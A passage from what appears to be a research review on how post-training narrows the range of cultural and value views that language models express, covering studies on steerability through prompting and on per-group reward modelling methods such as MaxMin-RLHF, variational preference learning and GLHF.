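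SFT halved the spread and opened a gap between Western and other countries that the base model did not have. The preference stage restored a little of the spread. Since SFT does not use preference comparisons, pooling annotators' choices in a reward model cannot have caused the halving. Averaging could have contributed only indirectly, if the example answers came from assistants trained on people's pooled preferences.

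The variation in the base model's answers was at least partly noise. Ziaei always took the model's most probable answer, so its answers varied only between personas. They varied more than real people's answers do, and their average error was 1.12 scale points, compared with 0.93 after SFT. Yet the base model's answer distributions were closer to the real ones than any other model's in the study. It seems to have reproduced the range of opinion fairly well while often assigning answers to the wrong personas.

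None of the four general-purpose versions predicted individuals' answers well. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any of them.

The size of the SFT effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the base model received plain text to complete while the tuned models received chat instructions, and Khan and colleagues' results suggest that format alone can matter a great deal. Second, the study used each model's most probable answer, which hides any remaining uncertainty in its probabilities. Ziaei found that random sampling hardly restored the spread, but tested only models further tuned on survey answers. The SFT version may therefore have kept more variety in its probabilities than the ratio of 0.59 suggests.

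A ratio below 1 is not always a fault, because a persona of about 60 words leaves much of a person's opinion undetermined. Ziaei estimated that an ideal predictor giving its best single guess for each persona would have a ratio of about 0.31. The general-purpose versions all have higher ratios.

Further tuning on survey answers raised accuracy by eight points but cut the ratio for Nigeria to 0.11, far below the 0.31 that Ziaei estimated for an ideal predictor. The ratios for Ethiopia and Kenya also fell below their estimates, while those for the Western countries stayed at roughly twice theirs. For the three African countries, the model's answers left out differences of opinion that the personas could have helped it predict.

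The harm also depends on the question. Nearly everyone in the survey says that family is very important, so a model that always gives that answer misses little. When asked whether a man may be justified in beating his wife, the survey-tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Most people would want an assistant to reject such violence when asked for its view, but a researcher who used the model to simulate Kenyan opinion would wrongly conclude that nobody there defends it.

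Most other post-trained models in the study, including commercial ones, also had less of the human spread for non-Western countries than for Western ones. But the small Chinese model Qwen 3.5 9B had almost no such gap, so the base model or the developer's training recipe must matter too.

### Where the loss occurs depends on the data

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares different training data for the same base model. It uses Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage. SFT for the Think version used about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. The Instruct version then received further SFT on examples from a broader set of sources. Both went through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

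The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change in this variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

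Preference tuning appears to remove little variety from Think but a lot from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues explain that SFT on two models' answers had already removed most of the variety in Think before DPO began. A researcher who studied only one of these versions could easily attribute the loss to the wrong stage.

The study is the best evidence here for the influence of data, though it does not fully isolate that influence. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT, so its figure of −38 combines the earlier collapse with a partial recovery. The two versions also used different preference data. Their shared training may partly explain why they ended with similar amounts of variety.

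Neither result shows what happens when annotators disagree. Instruct's preference data included pairs judged by a GPT model, and the rewards in the last stage came largely from automatic checks. RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety but was much less capable. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93%.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained in one programming test, but 83% remained in a test of following precise instructions. Researchers can't run this check on questions of value, because those have no agreed correct answers.

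The results on PRISM's value-related prompts are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. Think lost 78% of its variety on these prompts, while an AI judge preferred its replies to the base model's in more than 80% of comparisons. According to an automatic classifier, Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, but Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different positions or mere inconsistency. They note that their measures can detect narrowing but not which perspectives have disappeared. Sixteen secular consolations that use different arguments could score as more varied than a mixture of secular and religious ones in similar language.

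In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) also found that the older Olmo 2 7B lost the most diversity at SFT. They gave another language model several answers to the same prompt and measured how well it predicted the next one. Answers that are easy to predict from the others count as less diverse, and a correction keeps nonsense from counting as diversity. On one set of prompts, the diversity score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 in the final model. On a second set, SFT accounted for a little over three fifths of the total decline.

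The later losses are less certain. Khoriaty and colleagues call the decline from SFT to DPO significant on both sets, but their figures for the first set include a p-value of 1.0, which would mean no evidence of a decline. The p-value for the second set is tiny. They measured variety in general writing tasks, not in values, and they too prompted the base model differently from the tuned ones.

To isolate the effect of averaging, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same prompts and candidate answers, with the same optimisation strength. One copy would learn from the pooled choices of people who disagree, and each of the others from the choices of a single group or person. If the copies trained on a single group narrowed just as much, pooling would not be the cause of the narrowing.

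### Better-liked answers with less variety

People can like a model's answers even when those answers cover a narrower range of values. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) collected human-written story morals for 14 language-culture pairs and compared them with morals written by models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. The models' morals were close in meaning to the human ones, and human evaluators preferred them. But they varied much less across languages and concentrated on a smaller set of widely shared values.

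One would expect this result from training that rewards broadly acceptable answers, as the Borda rule does, but also from a model that learned to write mainly in English, or from SFT on another model's answers. The study compared finished models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Lessons Without Borders?* reports that the researchers checked for contributions that closely resembled GPT-4o's and replaced those they suspected of being AI-written. Without the check, AI-written text could have been counted as human. But the check may also have made the human morals look slightly more distinctive, because people sometimes arrive at the same moral as a model on their own, and discarding those cases would widen the measured difference.

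### Evidence against a steady decline

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that later models made more varied claims about the world than earlier ones. If post-training erased more variety with each new model, the later models should have been narrower. They tested 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests per topic. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

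To measure diversity, they calculated

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. D is the number of equally common groups that would be as diverse as the actual mixture. If a model gave a secular and a religious consolation equally often, D would be 2. With a split of 88% to 12%, which the earlier example reached at β = 10, D would be about 1.4.

Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's diversity score averaged 2,621, the highest of any system in the study. The top web pages from a Google search were more diverse, at 3,110. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Letting models consult web pages while answering raised their scores.

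The increase is good evidence against the idea that models inevitably become narrower, but it doesn't show that post-training preserves variety. Wright and colleagues did not test base models, and a new generation usually differs from the last in data, size and every stage of training. GPT-5 could be more diverse than GPT-4o and still be much less diverse than its own base model.

Diversity of claims is also different from diversity of values. A model could mention many more facts about funeral customs and still recommend the same consolation every time. Each answer may also contain more than before. Lake and colleagues argue that longer answers can combine views that a base model would spread over several answers.

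The additional claims also did not come equally from all cultures. Wright and colleagues took topics tied to eight countries and compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones for five countries, and no country showed a significant difference in the other direction. The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging or of any training stage, and a shortage of local-language text in pretraining could explain the result.

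Tests of cultural knowledge provide a different kind of contrary evidence. NormAd contains about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, a model must decide whether a character's behaviour follows the local norm, breaks it or does neither. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) report in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* that the benchmark's creators found preference-tuned models more accurate than those with SFT alone. Preference tuning therefore need not destroy a model's knowledge of cultural norms, and may make that knowledge easier to use.

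That finding is compatible with default collapse, because NormAd always names the country. The scores also suggest that the models may not know many of the norms. When Ki and colleagues tested seven small models without telling them the relevant norm, accuracy ranged from 43% to 51%, compared with 36% for always answering "yes".

NormAd also cannot detect a loss of variety within countries, because each story has one correct answer. In Ziaei's data, a predictor that assigned everyone their country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any model in the study, but its dispersion ratio would have been zero.

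## Whether prompting can recover the views a model no longer gives by default

A model's secular default does little harm to a bereaved Catholic family if mentioning their faith is enough to change the reply. Tests of default answers don't include such a request, so researchers have to test steerability separately. They also have to check that the new answer accurately reflects the group's views, because a model can respond to a label with stereotypes, as Wu and Bodhwani point out.

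### Training a model towards one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues measured how training affects both a model's defaults and its steerability. Each CDEval question offers two reasonable actions from opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers trained twelve copies of a model, one towards each end of each dimension. For example, one copy learned to always set a trip's itinerary in advance, and another learned to leave it open. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on 1,536 others, including every question about work or family, so neither topic appeared in training.

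Each copy took three tests. In the default test, it chose between the two actions with no perspective stated. In the steering test, the prompt stated a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to follow it without exception. In the recognition test, the model only had to pick the action that matched the principle. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model chose the matching action for the principles at both ends of the dimension. A model that gave the same answer whatever the principle would score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

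The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 before and after SFT. The last column gives results for the same copies after a second round of training that used only recognition questions. An AI judge scored the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced.

| Test | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: chooses the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
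| Steering: follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition: identifies both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text default (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steering (7 = requested side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After SFT, the copies almost always chose the trained side, whatever the instruction. The results for work and family were nearly the same as for familiar topics, with 99% defaults and 1% steerability. This suggests that the copies had learned a general preference, not just a set of answers. But all the questions have a similar form, and Dierking and colleagues limit their claims to the benchmark.

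The loss was much milder when the copies answered in their own words. When the prompt asked for the side opposed to their training, their average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, but the answers still leaned towards the requested side. Near the end of training, the same copies that almost never picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it. Someone who asks for advice in ordinary prose would therefore notice a smaller loss than they would expect from the multiple-choice figures.

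The multiple-choice figures also have a technical weakness, because Dierking and colleagues trained the copies on whole sentences but tested them on the letters A and B. After training, some copies gave the letters almost no probability. These low probabilities do not explain the collapse, because steerability was at most 0.9% even in the six copies that still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

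### DPO, RLHF and disagreeing annotators

DPO separated the two kinds of loss most clearly. Training GPT-4.1 mini on preferences that always favoured one side made its default views collapse almost completely at every optimisation strength. Steerability, however, stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. Two models can therefore have the same narrow default even if only one of them follows a contrary instruction.

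With RLHF on Llama-3.1, the model's default answers depended on β. When all the labels favoured one side, the model chose that side on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. Multiple-choice steerability also fell faster at higher β, which the team interprets as a sign that optimisation pressure itself reduces steerability.

The free-text results don't fit that reading well, because steerability fell with longer training and the weakly optimised models ended up with lower scores (4.31 at β = 10) than the most strongly optimised ones (5.38 at β = 1,000). At β = 10, the models gave the two answer letters only 13% of the probability, and the judge rejected about 31% of their free-text answers as malformed. Some of the apparent loss of steerability in these runs may therefore be general damage to the model.

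The researchers imitated disagreement by flipping the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. These runs most resemble training on pooled human preferences. Each question still had only one label, so the disagreement was spread across questions, as in HH and PRISM.

| Labels favouring the trained side | Default at β = 5 | Default at β = 1,000 |
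|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

A minority of one in four made no difference under strong optimisation. The reward model had learned to favour the majority's side in general, and did so on nearly every question, including new ones. With a 55–45 split, the default still shifted, but less, which Dierking and colleagues attribute to the small reward gaps, typically 0.01 or less.

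The direction of the gaps probably matters as well. At β = 1,000, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. According to the team's figures, the reward models trained on 55–45 labels scored the majority's side higher on only about two thirds of the held-out questions. A model with a default of 70% may therefore strongly favor the majority's side on some questions and the minority's on others.

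Randomly flipped labels are an imperfect stand-in for cultural differences, because they follow no pattern across questions that a reward model could learn. The mixed-label figures also cover only the model's default answers. They show that pooling in a modest minority's labels can narrow those answers, but not how much it reduces steerability.

### Failing to recognise a view and refusing to give it

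When a model doesn't follow an instruction to express a particular view, it may be unable to recognise which answer fits that view, or it may recognise the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. Steering and recognition mostly declined together, and on most questions where steering failed, recognition had failed too. On a smaller group of questions, models recognised the fitting answer but didn't give it.

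To test the connection, the second round of training used questions with correct answers for both ends of each dimension, but no instructions to adopt either end. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, and to at least 93% on work and family questions. Most copies kept their trained default, though in one it weakened sharply, to 35%. The recovery needed few updates, which suggests but does not prove that much of the relevant knowledge had survived. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one could have transferred directly to the other. Recognition training leaves the default narrow in most cases, and the team proposes a separate objective, stance-distribution matching, to address this.

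The connection between recognition and steerability looks weaker in a smaller replication with American survey questions. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 towards the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, and in other runs towards those of atheists or Protestants. On the political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%. Evidently, the model was already poor at linking these groups to their views before the one-sided training.

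The main limitation of all these experiments is that the training signal was one-sided. Dierking and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect and say that it doesn't represent deployed models, which learn many tasks and values at once. A company's training data will usually include requests to write from different viewpoints, and these requests could help keep the model steerable.

### Steerability in released models

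*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of ordinary post-training by comparing base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompts contained examples rather than a stated perspective. For instance, a model was given one person's answers to several survey questions and had to predict that person's next answer. After post-training, accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons, rose significantly in 7 and did not change significantly in the rest. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, again with examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in only 2. The post-trained models could still use examples, but they were worse at using them to override their expectations.

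Results for individual World Values Survey respondents suggest that post-training can make a model put too much probability on its best guess, leaving little for other answers. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. But the typical probability Gemma gave a person's real answer fell from about 22% in the base version to under 2% in the tuned version. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported losses.) The drop was much smaller for Llama. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the change came from averaging preferences.

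### What naming a country achieves

Most users will not supply a set of worked examples and are more likely to mention where they come from. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four models, all of which now have newer versions, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They used 13 combinations of language and country, from Arabic in Egypt to French in Canada. The researchers measured the distance between a model's answer and the country's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then recorded how much each change to the prompt reduced that distance. A negative figure means that the model's answers moved further from the country's.

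| Model | Distance with no country named | Local language only | "I am from …" | "Answer as if you are from …" | Predict how someone from there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

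Even the best prompts removed only about a fifth of the distance. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because each model gave one answer per question and no single answer can match the range of views in a country where people disagree. Gemini's figures exclude the questions it refused to answer, which made up about a fifth of the prediction test.

The weak effect of "I am from …" isn't necessarily a fault, because a user who mentions being from Egypt before asking a question hasn't asked for the typical Egyptian's opinion and might resent getting it. The stronger effect of the prediction prompt shows that the models have more information about national differences than they use when a user only mentions a country.

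That knowledge is uneven. The models improved most on religion, including the importance of God, and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose values differ clearly from an English-language default. They did poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the same prompts changed the answers considerably but hardly improved them, and made Qwen's predictions worse. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries.

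Smaller models built for a particular language did not do better than larger general ones. When Jais, an Arabic model with 8 billion parameters, was prompted to predict how people in three Arab countries would respond, its answers moved slightly further from the real ones, while those of all four larger general models moved closer. None of these tests included base models, so they measure what prompting can recover but not what post-training removed.

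### When a country prompt produces a caricature

A model can also exaggerate the differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open models simulate 300 respondents per country and calculated how far each country's answers lay from the average across countries. They divided the result by the same figure for real people. A score of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. Lower scores indicate flattening, and higher scores indicate caricature.

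When the prompt said only that the respondent was born and lived in a certain country, the scores ranged from 184% to 501%. Longer personas, with details of personality, beliefs and lifestyle, had the opposite effect and scored between 14% and 59%. A third method, which expanded one-line character descriptions, scored between 44% and 99%. The detailed personas still came closest to each country's real answers in most of the tests, so judging the methods only by that match would favor the one that erased the most difference between countries.

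The word "caricature" may overstate the problem with short prompts. The measure treats answer options as unordered categories, so if every simulated German chose 6 on a ten-point scale and every simulated Australian chose 7, the two countries would count as completely different. A high score can therefore result from less variety within countries as well as from exaggerated differences between them. The measure also does not capture the direction of differences, so two countries could swap positions without changing the score. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the traits in the detailed personas came from the same list for every country, which would cause some flattening in any model.

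Adding more description to a prompt doesn't automatically make the answer more faithful. A page of unrelated biography may obscure the one relevant fact.

### Finding examples through coherence

Examples can convey a perspective more precisely than a label, but somebody has to supply them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) generates them from a base model, on the theory that it still contains views that the tuned model seldom expresses. The method adapts an algorithm from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) that uses no human judgements and looks for labels that are consistent with one another.

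1. Write claims of the form "most people in Turkey would answer this question with 'yes'". Give a few of them random labels, true or false.
2. Pick another claim and have the base model choose its more probable label, given all the labels so far.
3. Repair contradictions, such as labelling both "yes" and "no" true for the same question.
4. Score the whole set as α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − the number of contradictions. The first term is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest, and α sets its weight.
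5. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T). The number T shrinks as the search goes on, so early mistakes don't trap it.
6. Repeat, then put the labelled claims into the tuned model's prompt as examples and ask it a new question about the same country.

When the prompt only named the country, Llama-3.1-70B gave the correct majority or most common answer on 63.9% of questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Adding the generated examples raised this to 71.7%, about the same as with examples that had true survey labels (71.2%). On questions about American political groups, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.9%. An AI judge also scored open-ended political answers out of 5 for how well they represented a group. The score for Republicans rose from 2.80 to 3.88, while the score for Democrats, already 4.75, hardly changed. The tuned model could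 therefore express the Republican view considerably better than it did when given only the label.

Mahbub and colleagues attribute the gains to the labels' coherence rather than their accuracy. When they scrambled the labels so that the same share was correct but they fit together less well, performance dropped. They report a drop of roughly eight points on GlobalOpinionQA, although their results for the separate test splits imply just under five.

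The method did not significantly improve accuracy for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy fell for Brazil. One would expect this weakness from Wen and colleagues' earlier test with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, which showed that the original algorithm does no better than chance when the base model has not learned the relevant standard. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves more generally that such methods succeed when the pretrained model's predictions approximate the true data. If the pretraining text contains little about what Nigerians think, the algorithm may find a consistent set of opinions that few Nigerians hold.

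A little human input may correct this. Mahbub and colleagues identified the claims whose labels were hardest to predict from the others, supplied the true survey answer for four of them and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%. When they chose the four claims at random, it reached 42%. Such a large gain from four answers calls for caution, especially because all these searches used the same random seed.

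Favouring coherence also limits pluralism. The algorithm looks for each country's most common answers and favours coherent sets, in which the answers predict one another. But people combine opinions that don't usually go together. Including the answers of a devout Turk with liberal views on divorce would make the set less coherent, so the method can improve a model's picture of the typical Turk without restoring any variety among Turks.

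### Changed defaults and lost abilities

On religion and other well-documented contrasts, the narrowing seems to be mostly a change in which views models give by default. When models are asked to predict how people in Jordan or India would answer, their answers shift in the right direction, and Zhang and colleagues got many more answers expressing traditional values just by asking for diverse values. A parent who tells the model the family's faith has a good chance of getting a suitable consolation.

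The weaker response to examples of an individual's views looks more like a partial loss of ability, since the base versions of the same models adapt better. Such a loss can be severe. In the worst cases in the one-sided training experiments, no instruction the researchers tried reliably restored the opposing choice, though a short course of further training did. Developers can do that training, but chatbot users can't.

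The base model probably never learned some of the missing views. Gentler post-training would not help where even a search of the base model fails to find them, as it did for Nigeria. The remedy there is to ask more Nigerians for their views. Prompts have been least successful at recovering the variety of views within a country. A short label tends to produce the views of one typical citizen, and it remains unclear whether the model lacks the other views or the prompt fails to bring them out.

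## Training a separate reward or model for each group

Instead of prompting a model that is already trained, developers can fit a separate reward for each group or tune a separate model on each group's preferences. Training then doesn't have to average a devout annotator's choices with a secular annotator's. The least demanding methods need only a record of which choices came from the same person. Others need data on which groups people belong to, both during training and when people use the assistant.

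### Raising the reward of the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They compared the model trained on everyone's choices with the model that would be best for one group alone. Their lower bound on the gap between the two grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive, as its share of the annotators shrinks, and as optimisation gets stronger.

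When two groups want different replies, no single model can be the best one for both, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues propose, so "impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The more useful part of the result is that small, distinctive groups can expect to lose the most.

Their method first sorts annotators into groups that nobody has labelled:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects to find.
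2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that annotator's choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own annotators.
4. Repeat until the assignments settle.

This is a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit data whose categories are unknown. Training then adjusts a single language model to maximise

(the lowest average reward of any group) − (1/β) × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

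At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and changes the model to raise that reward. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which puts the worst-off first.

Suppose 90% of families want a secular consolation and 10% want a religious one. Each group's reward is 1 for the reply it wants and 0 for the other, and the model can't tell which group a family belongs to. If the model gives the secular reply a share s of the time, the secular group's average reward is s and the religious group's is 1 − s. Leaving the KL penalty aside, ordinary training maximises 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s), so the model always gives the secular reply. Max-min training maximises the smaller of s and 1 − s, so the model gives each reply half the time. The share of families who get the reply they want falls from 90% to 50%. The model would also give each reply half the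 time if the minority were 1%, because max-min training ignores group size.

The rule also requires the groups' rewards to be on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. Choices depend only on differences between scores, so a reward model that added 0.5 to every score would fit the data equally well. If the secular group's reward model did this, the two averages would be equal at s = 0.25. The language model would then give secular replies only a quarter of the time, although nobody's preferences had changed.

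*MPO* (2025) connects the max-min rule with weighted averaging. The lowest group reward equals the lowest weighted average that any choice of group weights can produce. Max-min training therefore still averages across groups, but the weights depend on which groups are worst off instead of how many annotators each group has.

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with contrasting preferences and measured how often a single pooled reward model predicted each group's choices.

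| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Even when one group was only twice the size of the other, the pooled reward model did no better than chance for the smaller group. The sorting procedure put every simulated annotator in the right group after four rounds.

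The gains in the trained language models are harder to judge. By the second group's standards, max-min models beat the starting model in 56% to 60% of comparisons, while models trained on a pooled reward beat it in 45% to 46% when that group was outnumbered ten to one. But the max-min runs seem to have used annotators split evenly between the groups, and pooled training on an even split reached 52% to 54%. With an even split in both cases, the gain was therefore 2 to 8 points, measured on only 50 test prompts.

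In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced long positive reviews, while max-min training produced short positive ones. Max-min training could satisfy both groups because a review can be both short and positive. The same solution isn't available for the bereaved parent, because a reply can't say both that the grandfather is in heaven and that his life is over.

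### Inferring preferences from a few choices

A model with information about the user doesn't have to compromise between groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a user wants from a few of that user's choices, without demographic information or named groups.

A small network called an encoder reads several comparisons by one person. It outputs a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarises the person's preferences. The reward model scores each answer in the light of z:

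P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

Training maximises the average of

log P(the person's choice | z) − KL(inferred distribution of z ‖ standard distribution).

The first term is high when z explains the person's choices. The KL term discourages the encoder from inferring more from a few choices than they support. The trained reward model can adapt to a new user without further training.

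Poddar and colleagues also found that rewards for some values of z were far larger than for others, which made it harder to train one model for everybody. They replaced the raw reward with the average probability that a given person would prefer the answer to others in the data. This per-person Borda score always lies between 0 and 1.

For their language tests, the researchers created artificial users with known differences. Two users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. On the comparisons that divided them, a standard reward model predicted 63% of choices correctly and the new one predicted all of them. In another dataset, one user judged answers by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and the new method raised accuracy from 50% to 75% with GPT-2. With four kinds of user, accuracy rose only from 53% to 61%. The researchers had removed comparisons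 on which all users agreed, so a pooled reward model was bound to do badly. The figures measure how well reward models predict choices, not how a chatbot trained on them would answer.

*PAL* (Chen, 2024) assumes that people's preferences have more in common. Its reward model learns a small set of prototypes, or typical patterns of preference, and describes each person as a weighted combination of them. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), this combination gives each user an ideal point among the model's numerical representations of answers, and answers closer to that point get a higher reward.

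A new user needs to make only a few choices, because the prototypes already exist and the model only has to learn how to weight them for that user. But if the prototypes came mostly from secular and Catholic annotators, there may be no combination that fits a family that believes the grandfather stays nearby as an ancestor.

Both methods also require users to reveal something first. Poddar and colleagues imagine a user answering two to eight survey questions, which a newly bereaved parent may not want to do. Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting individuals accurately does not show that a system covers the disagreement in a population.

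*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) argues for aligning models to communities rather than individuals, because most individuals supply too little data and a model for each person would cost too much. The benchmark covers 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit. The best of 17 models identified the comment a community preferred, usually from about four options, 40% of the time. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. Pooling data by community eases the shortage, but small communities still have too little.

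### A guarantee for overlapping groups

People belong to many groups at once, such as Egyptians, women and people under 30. If a developer names ten overlapping groups, people can have up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, and many of these will contain hardly any annotators. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* proposes groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), which avoids training separately on each combination. It works on one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers:

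1. Give every named group its own set of probabilities for the answers, and a weight.
2. When an annotator arrives, mix the probabilities of all the groups that the annotator belongs to.
3. Draw one answer from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and ask which the annotator prefers.
4. In each of the annotator's groups, make the winning answer more probable and the losing one less so. Give more weight to groups whose probabilities favoured the winner.
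5. After the last annotator, average the mixtures from all the rounds.

A new user then gets an answer drawn from the averaged mixture for that user's groups. With enough data, a group's members would not, on average, much prefer any fixed mixture of answers to what they receive. This holds for all the named groups at once.

The method also limits distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility, within each group. This limit equals the best possible one for a whole population, about 2.34 under the earlier assumptions. Distortion should be much lower in groups whose members agree, approaching 1 if nearly all of them share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give it.

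One comparison per annotator is enough. A group's error shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of annotators, so halving the error takes about four times as many annotators. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of annotators needs a total sample 50 times as large as a group that makes up half. Adding more groups requires little extra data, because the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

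GLHF measures each group against the best result available to that group, whereas methods that concentrate on the worst-off group can neglect the others. Suppose one group's average reward cannot rise above 0.4, while another group's is 0.5 and could reach 0.9. A max-min rule scores a model by its lowest group reward, so raising the second group's reward would not improve the score.

The paper tests the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. It uses six overlapping groups. One is everybody, and the other five are defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue as each of them. The ratings served as utilities, and the learning methods received only one simulated comparison per person. The table gives the distortion for whichever group fared worst.

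| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A random choice was better than learning from pooled comparisons for the worst-served group of coffee drinkers. Pooled learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups, as critics of averaging predict. Random choice did much worse in the second test, partly because two of the six answers were false.

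The coffee test uses real people's ratings, but the researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. In the second test, a language model supplied all the ratings. A larger limitation is that GLHF only learns how often to give each of a few existing answers to one prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover writing new answers to questions that no annotator has seen, which a chatbot has to do.

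### Adapting a global reward model to a country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward model trained on broad data and adapts a copy to each country. It uses English-language PRISM comparisons from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

Their method uses the global reward model to decide which comparisons matter. It first discards those on which the global model already agrees with the annotator. This leaves a third to a half of the data. It then multiplies each remaining comparison's contribution to the loss by

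W = min(e^((r(preferred) − r(rejected)) / T), 1),

where r is the global model's score and T sets how quickly the weight falls. If the global model gives the annotator's choice a 45% chance, the weight at T = 1 is 0.82. If it gives that choice a 5% chance, the weight is only 0.05.

Oh and colleagues reason that mild disagreement with the global model often reflects a real cultural difference, while strong disagreement is more likely to reflect an error or an extreme view. Giving less weight to strong disagreement is a sensible way to reduce the effect of careless annotators, but a country's ordinary view may also be far from the global model's. If the global model strongly favoured secular consolations, devout annotators' choices would have almost no effect.

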